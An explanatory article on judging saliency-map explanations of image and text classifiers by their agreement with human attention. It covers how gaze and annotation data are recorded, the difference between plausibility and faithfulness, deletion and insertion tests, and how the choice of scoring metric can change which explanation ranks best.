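# Human attention as a standard for judging machine explanations

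## What does it mean to judge a machine explanation by human attention?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of machine learning that tries to show why a model gave the output it did. For models that classify pictures or texts, the most familiar kind of explanation is the saliency map, a heatmap that marks the parts of the input said to have mattered to the output. There are many methods for making these maps, and two methods will often mark different parts of the same picture, so researchers need a way to grade the maps. One way is to compare a map with a record of where people look, or what they mark, when they do the same task, and give it a higher grade the more closely it matches.

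Such a grade is useful because different methods can explain the same label for the same picture differently. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *HSI*, show three heatmaps explaining why an image classifier labelled a photograph "goldfish". The heatmap from guided backpropagation mostly picks out edges, the one from Grad-CAM covers a region and ignores the edges, and the one from RISE is smooth but somewhat noisy. Someone choosing one of these methods for a medical scanner or a car has to decide which map is best, and can't do that just by looking at the goldfish example.

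### Ways of making a saliency map

The first two methods use gradients. A gradient here measures how much the score for "goldfish" would change if some quantity inside the network changed slightly. Guided backpropagation carries gradients from the output back to the pixels and sets negative values to zero on the way. This gives fine detail, but the method has a serious defect. As Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) point out in *Grad-CAM*, its maps for "cat" and "dog" look almost identical on a photograph of both animals.

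Their own method, Grad-CAM, stops earlier, at the network's last convolutional layer. This layer holds a stack of small grids, each recording where in the picture some learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over each grid to get its weight, adds up the weighted grids, and discards negative totals, which probably belong to other classes. For a class c the map is ReLU(Σₖ αₖ Aₖ), where Aₖ is a grid, αₖ is its weight for that class, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. In the networks they used, the map is coarse, only 14 cells by 14 stretched to cover the photograph, but it does separate the cat from the dog.

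RISE (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) is a perturbation method, which means it alters the input and observes the output. It covers an image with many random masks, runs each masked image through the model, and records the probability of the class. The saliency map is the sum of the masks, each weighted by the class probability recorded for that mask. The importance of a pixel λ is the expected value of f(I ⊙ M) given that M(λ) = 1, which is the model's average score f over all masks M of the image I that keep that pixel visible. RISE doesn't need access to the network's internals, unlike Grad-CAM, which needs its gradients.

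LIME (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, *Why Should I Trust You?*, 2016) fits a local surrogate, a simple model that approximates the complicated one near a single input. It samples variations of the input, collects the model's predictions for them, and fits a linear formula with few terms. Features with large coefficients count as important. On images, those features are superpixels, patches of adjoining pixels, and Petsiuk and colleagues object that these patches may miss the right regions. According to *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019), the fitting itself also introduces uncertainty that users should not overlook.

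These methods compute different quantities. One measures sensitivity to tiny changes, another the average score under heavy masking, and another the slope of a fitted line. Three heatmaps of a goldfish can therefore disagree without any of them containing a mistake, which is partly why they are hard to grade.

### Human attention and the assumption behind the benchmark

A human attention map is a heatmap of where people looked, clicked or marked on an input, usually pooled over several people. Eye-tracking maps are built from fixations, the brief pauses of the eye on one spot. Yang and colleagues recorded fixations while people explained in writing why a picture deserved its label. When a saliency map and a human attention map cover the same picture, a formula can express their similarity as a single number, the agreement score.

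The word "attention" has a second meaning in machine learning, which causes much confusion. Many neural networks contain attention weights, numbers that set how much each part of the input contributes at a given step. One early captioning system, for example, learned where in an image to direct these weights before it produced each word. A researcher can draw the weights as a heatmap and offer it as an explanation, which can then be graded like any other saliency map. But the shared name is not evidence that the weights behave like a person's gaze, so researchers need to measure whether they do.

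In 2016, Das and colleagues had people sharpen parts of a blurred picture to answer a question about it, then compared those parts with the attention weights of models answering the same question. Mohseni, Block and Ragan turned the idea into a general benchmark in *Quantitative Evaluation of Machine Learning Explanations* (2021), after a first version of the benchmark appeared in 2018. People marked the image regions or words most representative of a label, and their marks served as the standard for judging saliency maps.

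Yang and colleagues write that "good explainers should identify features of importance with similar strategies to humans". By this standard, a good explanation marks what people attend to when they do the same task. This leaves open what a high score shows. The explanation might be understandable, because a person can recognise the marked evidence as evidence. It might be true to the model. Or it might be useful, so that someone who sees it makes better decisions or notices more of the model's errors. An explanation need not have all three properties. It could be easy to understand but wrong about the model, or it could describe the model accurately without helping a doctor read a scan.

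*Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023) collects six reasons people give for judging explanations by how human-like they are. Human-like explanations are supposed to be easier to understand and to make the system more transparent and more trustworthy. People also judge one another's explanations by this standard. A human-like explanation is also supposed to indicate that the model has learned features like those people use, and that its prediction is a good one. These last two reasons are about the classifier. If a heatmap highlights the fish, this may be partly because the network has learned to recognise fish, and an agreement score cannot separate the network's contribution from the explanation method's.

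### Plausibility and faithfulness

Plausibility is how well an explanation matches what people find convincing or would point to themselves. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model used to reach its output. The distinction in this form comes from Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg, but other researchers use different terms. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022), a large review of how researchers evaluate explanations, calls plausibility "coherence" and faithfulness "correctness".

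Their example is a classifier that tells wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. A saliency map that highlights the snow will score badly against an outline of the animal, since it marks hardly any of the animal. Yet the map correctly shows what the classifier relies on, even though the classifier is a bad one. A map that highlighted the animal's face would look much better but would misrepresent how the classifier tells the animals apart.

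The example is easy because the reader knows about the snow in advance. Usually nobody does. An observer who sees an odd heatmap cannot tell whether the model used odd evidence or the explanation method misreported ordinary evidence. A sensible-looking heatmap is also ambiguous, because the method may have misreported odd evidence as ordinary. Mohseni and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark is not meant to measure fidelity to the model, and they assume that the explanations under test are already faithful. Readers who grant this large assumption can treat a low agreement score as a fact about the model, but others need a separate test of faithfulness alongside the score.

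### The deletion and insertion tests

Alongside comparisons with human attention, researchers usually run two tests that involve no people. Petsiuk and colleagues proposed these tests together with RISE because they thought comparing an explanation with human annotations measures only how well it imitates the annotators. If a network labels a picture "car" partly because of the road, a map that marks the road should get credit, but comparing that map with a box drawn around the car lowers its score.

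The deletion test uses the saliency map to rank the photograph's pixels from most to least important. The tester removes the top few by painting them a constant colour, runs the altered picture through the model, and records the probability of "goldfish". The tester then does the same with the next few pixels, and continues until the whole photograph is painted over. The score is the area under the curve of probability against the fraction of pixels removed. Lower is better, because the probability drops early if the map has found the pixels the model depends on. For example, if the probability starts at 0.9 and falls in a straight line to zero over the whole picture, the area is 0.45. If it falls in a straight line to zero by the time a fifth of the pixels are gone, and stays there, the area is 0.09.

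The insertion test reverses this process. The tester starts from a picture with almost no information, restores pixels in order of importance, and records how the probability rises. Here a larger area under the curve is better, because a good map should raise the goldfish probability with few pixels. Both tests can be used for other tasks if there is some output to track. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020), for instance, adapts them to models that draw boxes around objects, by measuring how similar the model's output on the partly covered picture is to the original detection.

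Petsiuk and colleagues used the deletion test to compare RISE, Grad-CAM and LIME on a goldfish photograph. RISE had the smallest area under the deletion curve, which makes its heatmap the best of the three by this test. But a single illustration in the paper that introduces RISE is weak evidence for a general ranking.

The tests have their own weaknesses, most of which come from altering the pictures. A photograph with a grey hole in it is unlike anything in the network's training data, so the network's response to it may be poor evidence of how it responds to the original. A classifier can also mistake an oval patch restored to an empty canvas for a balloon. Petsiuk and colleagues therefore start insertion from a heavily blurred picture, which has fewer of the sharp edges that can cause such errors. They do not blur for deletion, because a good classifier can fill in a small blurred patch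 from its surroundings, and the probability would barely change.

These choices affect which method scores best. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion because its early steps stay close to the real photograph, while the paper's insertion test starts from a black image, unlike any photograph. It also reports that insertion favours spread-out maps, since these restore useful secondary detail sooner. In its comparison, RISE does well on insertion, and the paper's own method, which can produce sharper maps, scores best on deletion. Nauta and colleagues note that retraining the network on pictures with the pixels already missing, a possible way around the problem, means the test is no longer about the original model.

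Deletion can also understate a region's importance when the evidence is redundant. If either the head or the tail of the fish is enough for the label, deleting the head alone changes the output little, however much the network used it. Deletion and insertion are better treated as approximations to faithfulness than as ground truth. They do at least test the model's response to altered images, which a comparison with human attention never does. An agreement score is computed from the two maps alone, so it would be the same if someone had drawn the saliency map by hand.

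### How common the practice is, and where reviewers file it

Nauta and colleagues examined 312 papers from twelve major computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020, each of which introduced an explanation method. A third of the papers supported their method only with hand-picked examples, and another 58 percent (181 papers) included some quantitative evaluation. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* cites this review and reports that 68 of the 181 papers (37.6 percent) used plausibility as a criterion, making it the most used of the review's twelve properties. It also cites a survey in which eight of 25 machine learning practitioners (32 percent) chose their explanation method for its plausibility.

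The review counts any comparison with what people would expect as plausibility, including comparisons with boxes around objects, object outlines and reference sentences, so fewer than 68 papers must have used maps of human attention. But 73 of the papers measured only one property, often plausibility. Where that property was plausibility, resemblance to human expectations was the only numerical evidence for the new method.

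A later, larger review, *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), gathered 362 publications that proposed ways of evaluating explanations without a user study, and merged the proposals into 41 groups. The largest group, with 119 references, compares explanations with a "ground truth" stored in a dataset. Deletion, insertion and related measures come next with 75. These are counts of publications that proposed a measure or a variant of one, so they don't show how often the measures are used.

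The summary table in that review lists the ground-truth group under both plausibility and fidelity, the review's term for faithfulness, but the detailed entry assigns each to a different part of the group. Fifty of the references use synthetic data, built so that the label depends on a known part of the input. In one such dataset, the pictures show artificial flowers, and a known part of the flower determines the class. A model that classifies them almost perfectly has presumably used that part, so an explanation that misses it is unfaithful, and the comparison counts as a test of fidelity. The other 69 references use human annotation. Dembinsky and colleagues assign these to plausibility, since the annotation records what people expect and a model may have arrived at the label in some other way. Nauta and colleagues had taken the same view three years earlier. They list human attention maps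 among the standards for testing coherence, and add that an explanation can be coherent or correct without being both.

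## How is human attention recorded, and whose attention is used?

A human attention map can come from an infrared camera in a laboratory, a webcam, a computer mouse or a drawing tool. Researchers use the same name for maps made in all these ways, although some record where people looked and others record what people decided was important. A saliency map can score well against one kind of human map and badly against another, so readers of an agreement score need to know how the human map was made.

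### From fixations to a map

Laboratory eye tracking is the most direct record of looking. People see sharply only in a small central area of vision, the fovea, so they move their eyes to inspect a picture. An infrared camera follows those movements while a chin rest keeps the head still. Müller, Dürschmidt and colleagues (2023), in *Do humans and Convolutional Neural Networks attend to similar areas*, used a tracker that took 1,000 readings a second. Software groups such readings into fixations, and researchers discard some of them. Müller and colleagues dropped fixations outside the picture and the first fixation of each trial, which began before the picture appeared. They also dropped fixations shorter than 180 milliseconds, which they took to reflect orientation in space more than identification.

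To make a map, researchers pool the fixations of everyone who viewed the picture, replace each fixation with a soft round blob, and add up the blobs. The blob is usually a Gaussian, the bell-shaped curve, with a standard deviation σ of one degree of visual angle. If the fixations lie at positions xᵢ, the height of the map at position x is H(x) = Σᵢ exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖² / 2σ²). Researchers then rescale the map, for example so that its highest value is 1.

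*What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* (Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues, 2016) describes a dataset for which 39 people looked at each photograph for two seconds. People typically make four to six fixations in that time, so each photograph's attention map contains roughly 160 to 230 blobs, one per fixation. Each blob is a Gaussian with a standard deviation of one degree of visual angle, or about 35 pixels in this dataset. A spot 35 pixels from a fixation therefore receives about 61 percent of the weight at the centre of the blob, and a spot 70 pixels away receives about 14 percent.

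Fixations are conventionally blurred by one degree of visual angle, which is roughly the size of the fovea, and the blur also allows for errors in the tracker. Bylinskii and colleagues warn that the amount of blur can change scores considerably. Yang and colleagues used half a degree. Müller and colleagues gave longer fixations more weight, so people who looked longer had more influence on the map. Their results hardly changed when they weighted every viewer equally.

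### Webcams, mice and drawing tools

Laboratory eye tracking is slow and expensive, so researchers have looked for substitutes that people can use at home. One is webcam software that estimates gaze from images of the eyes. In *Evaluating Webcam-based Gaze Data as an Alternative for Human Rationale Annotations*, Brandl, Eberle and colleagues (2024) tested it on ten people who used the same laptop under the same lighting. Calibration accuracy still ranged from 11 to 70 percent. The average was 54 percent for people without glasses and 20 percent for the four who wore them.

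Another substitute for eye tracking blurs the picture except in a window that follows the mouse cursor. SALICON, a popular dataset of this kind, covers thousands of photographs. *Saliency Revisited* (Tavakoli, Ahmed and colleagues, 2017) checked the method on 700 photographs that had both mouse and eye-tracking records. Mouse users agreed with one another less than eye-tracked viewers did. They also gave more attention to moving things than to faces, while eye-tracked viewers did the reverse. The pooled records of 90 mouse users matched the map from 15 eye-tracked viewers less well than those viewers' own records did, but this comparison favours the viewers because the map was made from their fixations.

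Tavakoli and colleagues also ranked eight programs that predict where people look. Rankings based on mouse and eye-tracking records of the same photographs had a correlation of 0.73, while rankings based on eye tracking for two different sets of photographs had a correlation of 0.95. Changing the recording method therefore affected the ranking more than changing the photographs did, and they advise against comparing programs on mouse data alone. The sample is small, and gaze predictors are not explanation methods, but a benchmark for explanations ranks its candidates in the same way, so its ranking could also depend on the recording method.

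With BubbleView, the viewer clicks on a blurred picture to reveal small round patches of it. Kim, Bylinskii and colleagues (2017) found that the clicks approximate eye fixations on photographs, web pages and charts, with less noise than continuous mouse movements. However, deciding where to click takes longer than moving the eyes. The researchers describe the clicks as showing what people "consciously choose to examine", and call the result an importance map.

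ClickMe, an online game, leaves the picture sharp and asks players to paint the parts that best help someone recognise a named object. In *Learning what and where to attend*, Linsley, Shiebler and colleagues (2018) used it to collect 472,946 maps of 196,499 images from 1,235 players. They then flashed partly masked pictures at 120 other people, who had about half a second to decide whether each showed an animal. People who saw the regions chosen by ClickMe players reached their best accuracy with only 6 percent of the pixels visible. Those who saw regions from SALICON, which people had uncovered while browsing without a task, did not reach their best accuracy until the whole picture was visible.

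ClickMe players earned points when a neural network recognised the object from the parts they painted. This might have taught them to paint what works for a network, which complicates using their maps to judge neural networks. Linsley and colleagues reply that the maps correlate strongly with those from an earlier version of the game, in which players were partnered with a person.

Drawing tools produce the most deliberate record of attention. People outline the relevant area with a mouse or stylus, or draw a box around the object. A box is the crudest option because it shows where the object is but not which parts helped someone recognise it.

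### Looking and judging

Müller and colleagues place the methods of recording attention on a "continuum of intentionality", with spontaneous gaze at one end and drawing at the other. Gaze recordings include places people looked at while searching and things that merely stood out. They can also miss evidence, because people often recognise a scene at a glance without moving their eyes. Drawing avoids these problems but relies on people knowing which parts of the image they used. Someone asked to mark the evidence for "desert" may outline all the sand, or an arbitrary patch of it.

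To compare ways of recording human attention, Müller and colleagues had 25 people classify the same 60 pictures three times. First they just pressed a key. The second time they deliberately looked at the areas most relevant to their decision, and the third time they also outlined the relevant area. The researchers pooled the records for each task into maps, kept the 5 percent of each picture with the most weight, and measured how much of that area two maps shared. They compared the human maps with Grad-CAM in the same way.

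| Type of picture | Gaze and drawing | Grad-CAM and gaze | Grad-CAM and drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single objects (lighthouses, windmills) | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Indoor scenes | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| Landscapes | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.06 |

*Share of area in common, with spontaneous gaze as the gaze task. Source: Müller and colleagues.*

Attention maps made from people's gaze and from their drawings differ moderately for an object such as a lighthouse and greatly for a landscape such as a desert. The combined drawings for an indoor scene covered 74 percent of the picture on average, compared with 18.5 percent for spontaneous gaze. The choice of method also affects Grad-CAM's score. With the same network and heatmaps, it scores 0.53 on single objects against drawings and 0.40 against gaze. On landscapes it scores higher against gaze, but the difference is not statistically reliable. Some of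 the gap between the methods may be due to the fixed task order, because people had already classified every picture twice before they drew on it.

Published work is often unclear about how human attention was recorded. Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Human and Model Attention*, treat eye-tracking data as the ground truth for explanations of birds, chest X-rays and faces. *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026) compares a network's attention with a "human fixation density map" from SALICON, but SALICON's maps come from mouse movements, not fixations. Readers have to look up how each dataset was recorded to know what either comparison measures.

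### Gaze and annotation in text

For text, the usual standard is a rationale, the words an annotator marks as justifying an answer. Brandl and colleagues asked whether webcam gaze could replace it. Their participants searched a short passage for the answer to a question, with 126 reading in English, 51 in Spanish and 19 in German. The researchers calculated the share of reading time each person spent on each word, then averaged the shares. The rationale was the answer itself, usually two or three words long.

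They then ranked five explanation methods for four language models in each language, once against gaze and once against the rationales. The two rankings were correlated in nine of the twelve combinations of model and language, with coefficients from 0.52 to 0.97. So gaze and annotation often produce similar rankings, but not reliably enough to be interchangeable. Attention weights from a network's first layer tended to do better against gaze than against rationales, so an eye-tracking benchmark would give more support for recommending them.

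Reading time was a fairly weak guide to which words belonged to the answer, scoring about 0.6 in English and Spanish and 0.7 in German, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Layer-wise relevance propagation, an explanation method that passes the output score back through the network layer by layer, scored between about 0.67 and 0.96. Its explanations often matched the annotators' marks better than the gaze of people answering the same question did.

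Part of the reason is poor webcam data, since a group of volunteers with better readings reached medians of 0.77 to 0.81 on a subset of the English texts. Readers also have to search for the answer, and the later it came in the passage, the less clearly it stood out in their gaze data, probably because they had read everything before it. Brandl and colleagues conclude that webcam gaze cannot yet fully replace good annotation but is useful where annotation is not feasible.

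### A benchmark of pooled judgements

Mohseni and colleagues built their benchmark by having people annotate 1,100 photographs and 400 texts. Ten workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, marked each item. In photographs, they outlined the areas that explained the named object. In film reviews, they selected the words and phrases that explained the positive or negative sentiment. Pooling the ten markings gives a graded mask, in which an area has more weight if more people chose it. In photographs of living things, people tended to choose the face.

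The researchers then cut away everything outside the object's exact outline to remove accidental marks, but this also removed marks that people made on purpose. If a worker circled the rails as evidence for "train", the finished mask would not include them. A saliency map that highlights the rails therefore scores lower, even when the annotators agreed that the rails were relevant.

*A Human-Grounded Evaluation Benchmark for Local Explanations of Machine Learning* (Mohseni and Ragan, 2018) presents the first version of the benchmark and uses it to test LIME. Ten people outlined the area most important for recognising the object in each of 100 photographs. Two electrical engineers and two physicians highlighted the relevant words in technical and medical newsgroup posts. On the photographs, roughly 39 percent of the area LIME marked fell inside the human outlines (a precision of 0.39), and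 LIME marked roughly 58 percent of the area inside those outlines (a recall of 0.58). Mohseni and Ragan attribute the low precision to irrelevant patches in LIME's explanations, though the classifier may have relied on those patches.

The later paper tested Grad-CAM on 100 photographs of cats and dogs. Mohseni and colleagues scored each heatmap as one minus the mean absolute error, which is the average pixel-by-pixel difference between the heatmap and a reference map. They did this once with ten people's pooled masks as the reference and once with a plain outline of the animal, in which every pixel counts equally. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.896, so heatmaps that scored better against the masks mostly scored better against the outline too.

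Two hundred people also rated the heatmaps from 1 to 10 for how well they explained the label. The ratings correlated at 0.428 with the scores from the pooled masks and at 0.268 with those from the outlines. The pooled-mask scores clearly predict the ratings better, but they account for only about 18 percent of the variation. Their advantage may also be smaller for objects without faces, where annotators have less reason to prefer one part over another.

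Raters in Mohseni and colleagues' experiment marked heatmaps down more for missing part of the animal than for spilling onto the background. They also rated LIME's blocky heatmaps lower than Grad-CAM's smooth ones for the same photographs, and the agreement scores did not account for the difference. The researchers interpret this as a possible bias towards a certain visual style. They analysed how scores relate to ratings and gave no average score for either method, so the experiment does not show which is closer to the human masks.

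### The Human Saliency Benchmark

Yang and colleagues built the Human Saliency Benchmark from eye tracking because they considered hand-marked features too subjective. To decide what task to give viewers, they first ran a pilot study in which 20 people looked freely at 160 photographs of 20 kinds of object, for five seconds each. In a second session, the participants saw the same photographs with labels and typed an explanation of why each label fitted.

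The researchers summarised each person's gaze in each task with a hidden Markov model, a statistical model of the regions a person looked at and the probability of moving from one to another. They then sorted the 40 summaries into an "explorative" group, with large regions and widely spread fixations, and a "focused" group, concentrated on a few small regions. People's gaze was closer to the focused pattern when they were explaining than when they were viewing freely, a large difference of about 1.1 standard deviations. During free viewing, they looked more often at things unrelated to the label. The explanation task always came second, so familiarity with the pictures may have contributed to the difference.

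This need not conflict with Müller and colleagues' finding that deliberate pointing with the eyes gave much the same map as spontaneous gaze, because their viewers were classifying pictures in both conditions. Together the two studies suggest that giving people a task changes where they look, and that also telling them to look at the evidence changes it much less.

Yang and colleagues then chose whose gaze to use. They recruited 42 more people, for a total of 62 explainers aged 18 to 37, 52 of them women. Two data scientists rated the typed explanations on a seven-point scale. People with a more explorative gaze wrote better-rated explanations (partial correlation 0.48, controlling for English proficiency), so the researchers built the benchmark only from the 47 explainers in the explorative group.

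The researchers chose a task that narrows people's gaze, but used only the data from participants who looked most widely. This is defensible if looking widely during an explanation takes in more of the relevant features. But the correlation between wider gaze and higher-rated explanations doesn't show that looking more widely made the explanations better. People who intended to write more may have looked at more parts of the object, and the raters may have preferred longer answers. The resulting "ground truth" is the gaze of mostly young women in Hong Kong whose way of looking was associated with explanations that two computer vision specialists rated highly. Pooling all 62 participants would not have been neutral either, because the most common way of looking would have dominated the map.

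### Benchmarks made of predicted gaze

A set of 160 photographs is small for a benchmark, and recording more gaze is expensive. Yang and colleagues therefore trained a neural network, the Human Saliency Imitator, to predict the human attention map from a photograph and a label. They first trained it on SALICON, which they describe as eye-movement data although it consists of mouse movements. Because SALICON has no labels to explain, they used object outlines to split each record into one map per object. They then trained the imitator further on their own gaze data.

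On photographs held back from the second stage of training, the predicted maps had an average correlation of 0.882 with the real ones, compared with 0.73 for an imitator trained on SALICON alone. A simpler version that never received the label did almost as well, at 0.875. Most of the photographs have one obvious object, so a network can predict where people will look without receiving the label they are explaining. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether the imitator could produce different maps for "cat" and "dog" in a photograph of both.

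The researchers applied the imitator to 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, and ranked three explanation methods by their mean absolute error against the predicted maps. RISE had the lowest error at 0.44, followed by Grad-CAM at 0.70 and guided backpropagation at 0.89. The predicted maps are smooth, like those of RISE, and tend to favour the centre of the picture. Guided backpropagation produces thin edges, which can score badly in a pixel-by-pixel comparison even when they lie on the right part of the object, so the ranking may partly reflect how smooth each method's heatmaps are.

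No one recorded human gaze on those 1,000 photographs, so the size of the imitator's errors on them is unknown, but results from other gaze predictors give reason for caution. *Modeling Saliency Dataset Bias* (Kümmerer, Khanuja and Bethge, 2025) reports that performance fell by more than 40 percent when predictors trained on one of five eye-tracking datasets were tested on the others. Performance was measured as the improvement over a baseline that uses only centre bias, people's tendency to look at the middle of an image. Training on four datasets and testing on the fifth still left 58 percent of that loss. The datasets differed in the strength of the centre bias, in how widely fixations scattered around objects, and in how object size affected gaze.

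The imitator's loss may well be smaller, because 144 of the 160 photographs in its second training stage also came from ImageNet, although they covered only 20 kinds of object and the test photographs covered 1,000. Kümmerer and colleagues also recovered most of their own predictor's lost performance by adjusting fewer than 20 of its settings, using gaze on about 50 new pictures. Recording gaze on a similar number of the ImageNet photographs would at least show how far off the imitator is. Without such a check, a benchmark of predicted gaze can still flag, with little effort, explanation methods whose maps look nothing like a person's, but a small difference between two methods could come from the imitator's mistakes.

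## How is agreement scored, and what does a score mean?

A formula computes an agreement score from two heatmaps of the same picture. Researchers use many such formulas, and the choice of formula can change which of two explanations scores as closer to the human map. For example, suppose a picture is divided into four cells and the human attention map gives them the values (0.1, 0.6, 0.2, 0.1), so people gave 60 percent of their attention to the second cell. One explanation method produces map A, (0.1, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1), and another produces map B, (0, 1, 0, 0). Map A spreads its weight much as people spread their attention, while map B puts all its weight on the cell they looked at most.

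### Comparing two whole maps

In the formulas below, Pᵢ is the saliency map's value in cell i, Qᵢ is the human map's value in the same cell, and n is the number of cells.

Pearson correlation measures how closely the two maps rise and fall together:

r = Σ(Pᵢ − P̄)(Qᵢ − Q̄) / √[Σ(Pᵢ − P̄)² · Σ(Qᵢ − Q̄)²]

Here P̄ and Q̄ are the averages of the two maps. The score runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no linear relation. Extra marks and missing marks lower the score equally. Making a whole map brighter, or stretching its contrast, does not change the score. In the example, B scores 0.98 and A scores 0.95. Map A narrows the gap between the second and third cells from 0.4 to 0.2, which lowers its score more than treating the three weaker cells as equal lowers B's.

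Spearman's rank correlation replaces each value with its rank and then applies the same formula, so only the order counts. Map A puts the cells in the same order as people did and scores 1. On a real photograph, people never look at most of the pixels, but the order of those pixels' near-zero values affects the score as much as the order of the few values that matter.

Histogram similarity, or SIM, scales each map to sum to 1, then adds up the smaller of the two values in each cell, Σ min(Pᵢ, Qᵢ). The result is the share of weight that the maps have in common, which is 0.9 for A and 0.6 for B. SIM penalises omissions more than extra marks. A map that marked all four cells equally would score 0.65, more than B, although it would contain no information about the picture.

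Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how poorly the saliency map predicts where people look: KL = Σ Qᵢ log(Qᵢ / Pᵢ). Identical maps score 0, and higher values are worse. Map A scores 0.03. Map B has zeros where people did look, so its divergence is infinite. To avoid this, researchers add a small constant to the formula. Map B scores 0.76 with a constant of 0.01, but 13.3 with the constant that Bylinskii and colleagues use, about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶, so its score depends mostly on the choice of constant. Jensen–Shannon similarity, a related measure, avoids infinite values by comparing each map with the average of the two. It runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

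Mean absolute error is the average absolute difference between the two maps, (1/n) Σ|Pᵢ − Qᵢ|. Unlike a correlation, it depends on the scale of the values, and it gives empty areas the same weight as marked ones. Suppose people marked a tenth of a picture at full strength and left the rest blank. A blank saliency map would have an error of 0.10. A map that marks the right tenth plus another 15 percent of the picture, all at full strength, would have a worse error of 0.15.

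To test how the scores treat omissions, Bylinskii and colleagues took human attention maps and set a random quarter of the above-average pixels to zero. Pearson correlation with the original maps fell only to 0.85, and SIM fell to 0.78. Divergence rose to 2.55, worse than the 2.09 a uniform map scores. Explanation methods that produce sparse maps will therefore do badly on divergence even when everything they mark is right.

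### Comparing a map with fixations or regions

Some scores use the individual fixations instead of a blurred human map. Normalized scanpath saliency (NSS) is the average value of the saliency map at the points where people looked, measured in standard deviations above the map's mean: NSS = (1/N) Σⱼ (P(xⱼ) − P̄) / σ, where P is the saliency map, P̄ and σ are its mean and standard deviation, and x₁ to x_N are the fixated points. Chance is 0, and a score of 1 means the map's values at the fixated points were on average one standard deviation above its mean.

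AUC-Judd treats the saliency map as a test for whether someone looked at a pixel. It keeps only the pixels above a threshold and records the share of fixations kept and the share of unfixated pixels kept. It repeats this at many thresholds, plots one share against the other, and takes the area under the curve. The result is the probability that a randomly chosen fixated pixel has a higher value than a randomly chosen unfixated one, so chance is 0.5. Only the order of the values matters, so low values spread across the background barely lower AUC-Judd, although they do lower NSS.

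Intersection over union (IoU) measures how much two regions overlap. The tester turns each map into a mask by keeping the pixels above a threshold, then divides the area the masks share by the area they cover together. IoU ignores differences in strength inside the masks. The pointing game uses even less of the saliency map, checking only whether its highest pixel falls inside the human region. The score is the share of pictures in which it does.

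| Score | Map A | Map B | Closer to the human map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 0.95 | 0.98 | B |
| Rank correlation | 1.00 | 0.82 | A |
| SIM | 0.90 | 0.60 | A |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence | 0.03 | infinite | A |
| Mean absolute error | 0.05 | 0.20 | A |
| NSS | 0.78 | 0.81 | B |
| AUC-Judd | 1.00 | 1.00 | tie |
| IoU, cut at 50% of each map's maximum | 0.50 | 1.00 | B |
| IoU, cut at 30% of each map's maximum | 1.00 | 0.50 | A |
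| Pointing game | hit | hit | tie |

*The four-cell example. NSS assumes ten fixations, split 1, 6, 2 and 1 among the cells. AUC-Judd and the pointing game count only the second cell as the place where people looked.*

Which map is the better explanation depends on what the reader wants to know. B is a reasonable choice for checking whether the method found the main piece of evidence, and A for checking whether it found the secondary evidence as well. A paper that reports only one score has made this choice, often without saying so.

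### Blurring, rescaling and thresholds

The two IoU rows differ only in the threshold, yet they give opposite results. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) lists inconsistent thresholds among the reasons why studies of explanation methods reach different results. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) avoids choosing a single threshold by calculating IoU at 101 thresholds from 0 to 1 and taking the area under the resulting curve. The score still depends on how a map's values are distributed. If one pixel is far brighter than the rest, the mask will be tiny at nearly every threshold.

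The form of the human reference matters too. In *Unpacking the Evaluators*, Karagoz, Ozcelebi and Meratnia (2026) turned the same object masks into four references: the full region, its outline, a box and a point. They compared explanations with each reference using five families of score, in versions with and without a threshold. The effect of the threshold depended on the family of score and the shape of the explanation.

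Rescaling can also reverse a result. Many researchers stretch each map so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. In the example, this turns the human map into (0, 1, 0.2, 0) and map A into (0, 1, 0.5, 0), and leaves B unchanged. The mean absolute error is then 0.075 for A and 0.05 for B, so B now has the lower error instead of A. Stretching does not change the Pearson correlation, but removing negative values does. Stefani and colleagues remove them for a method whose maps also mark evidence against the predicted class. Human gaze maps have no negative values to compare with that evidence.

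Blurring matters because most of these formulas ignore distance. Under SIM, a saliency map that marks a spot just beside the one people looked at scores no higher than a map that marks the opposite corner, unless blurring makes the marked spot overlap the human one. The score therefore depends partly on the amount of blur. Bylinskii and colleagues show that even a spot in exactly the right place reaches the top SIM score only if its blur is as wide as the human map's. Blurring every map to the width that maximizes its score reduces the advantage of methods whose maps are already smooth, but also erases any fine detail that a sharper method got right.

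### What to compare a score with

A score of 0.4 is hard to interpret without reference points. Bylinskii and colleagues calculated several for a set of 300 photographs that people viewed without an assigned task.

| Map compared with people's gaze | Pearson | SIM | AUC-Judd | NSS | Divergence (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited number of other viewers (estimate) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 3.29 | 0 |
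| One other viewer | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.80 | 1.65 | 6.19 |
| Centre-bias map | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 1.24 |
| Human map of another photograph | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.68 | 0.49 | 6.12 |
| Same value everywhere | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 2.09 |

*Source: Bylinskii and colleagues.*

A blank grey map gets a SIM of 0.33, so that score doesn't show even modest agreement. The centre-bias map, a soft blob in the middle of the picture that is the same for every photograph, scores better on SIM and divergence than a real person's map does. One person's map is sparse and misses places where others looked, which makes both scores much worse.

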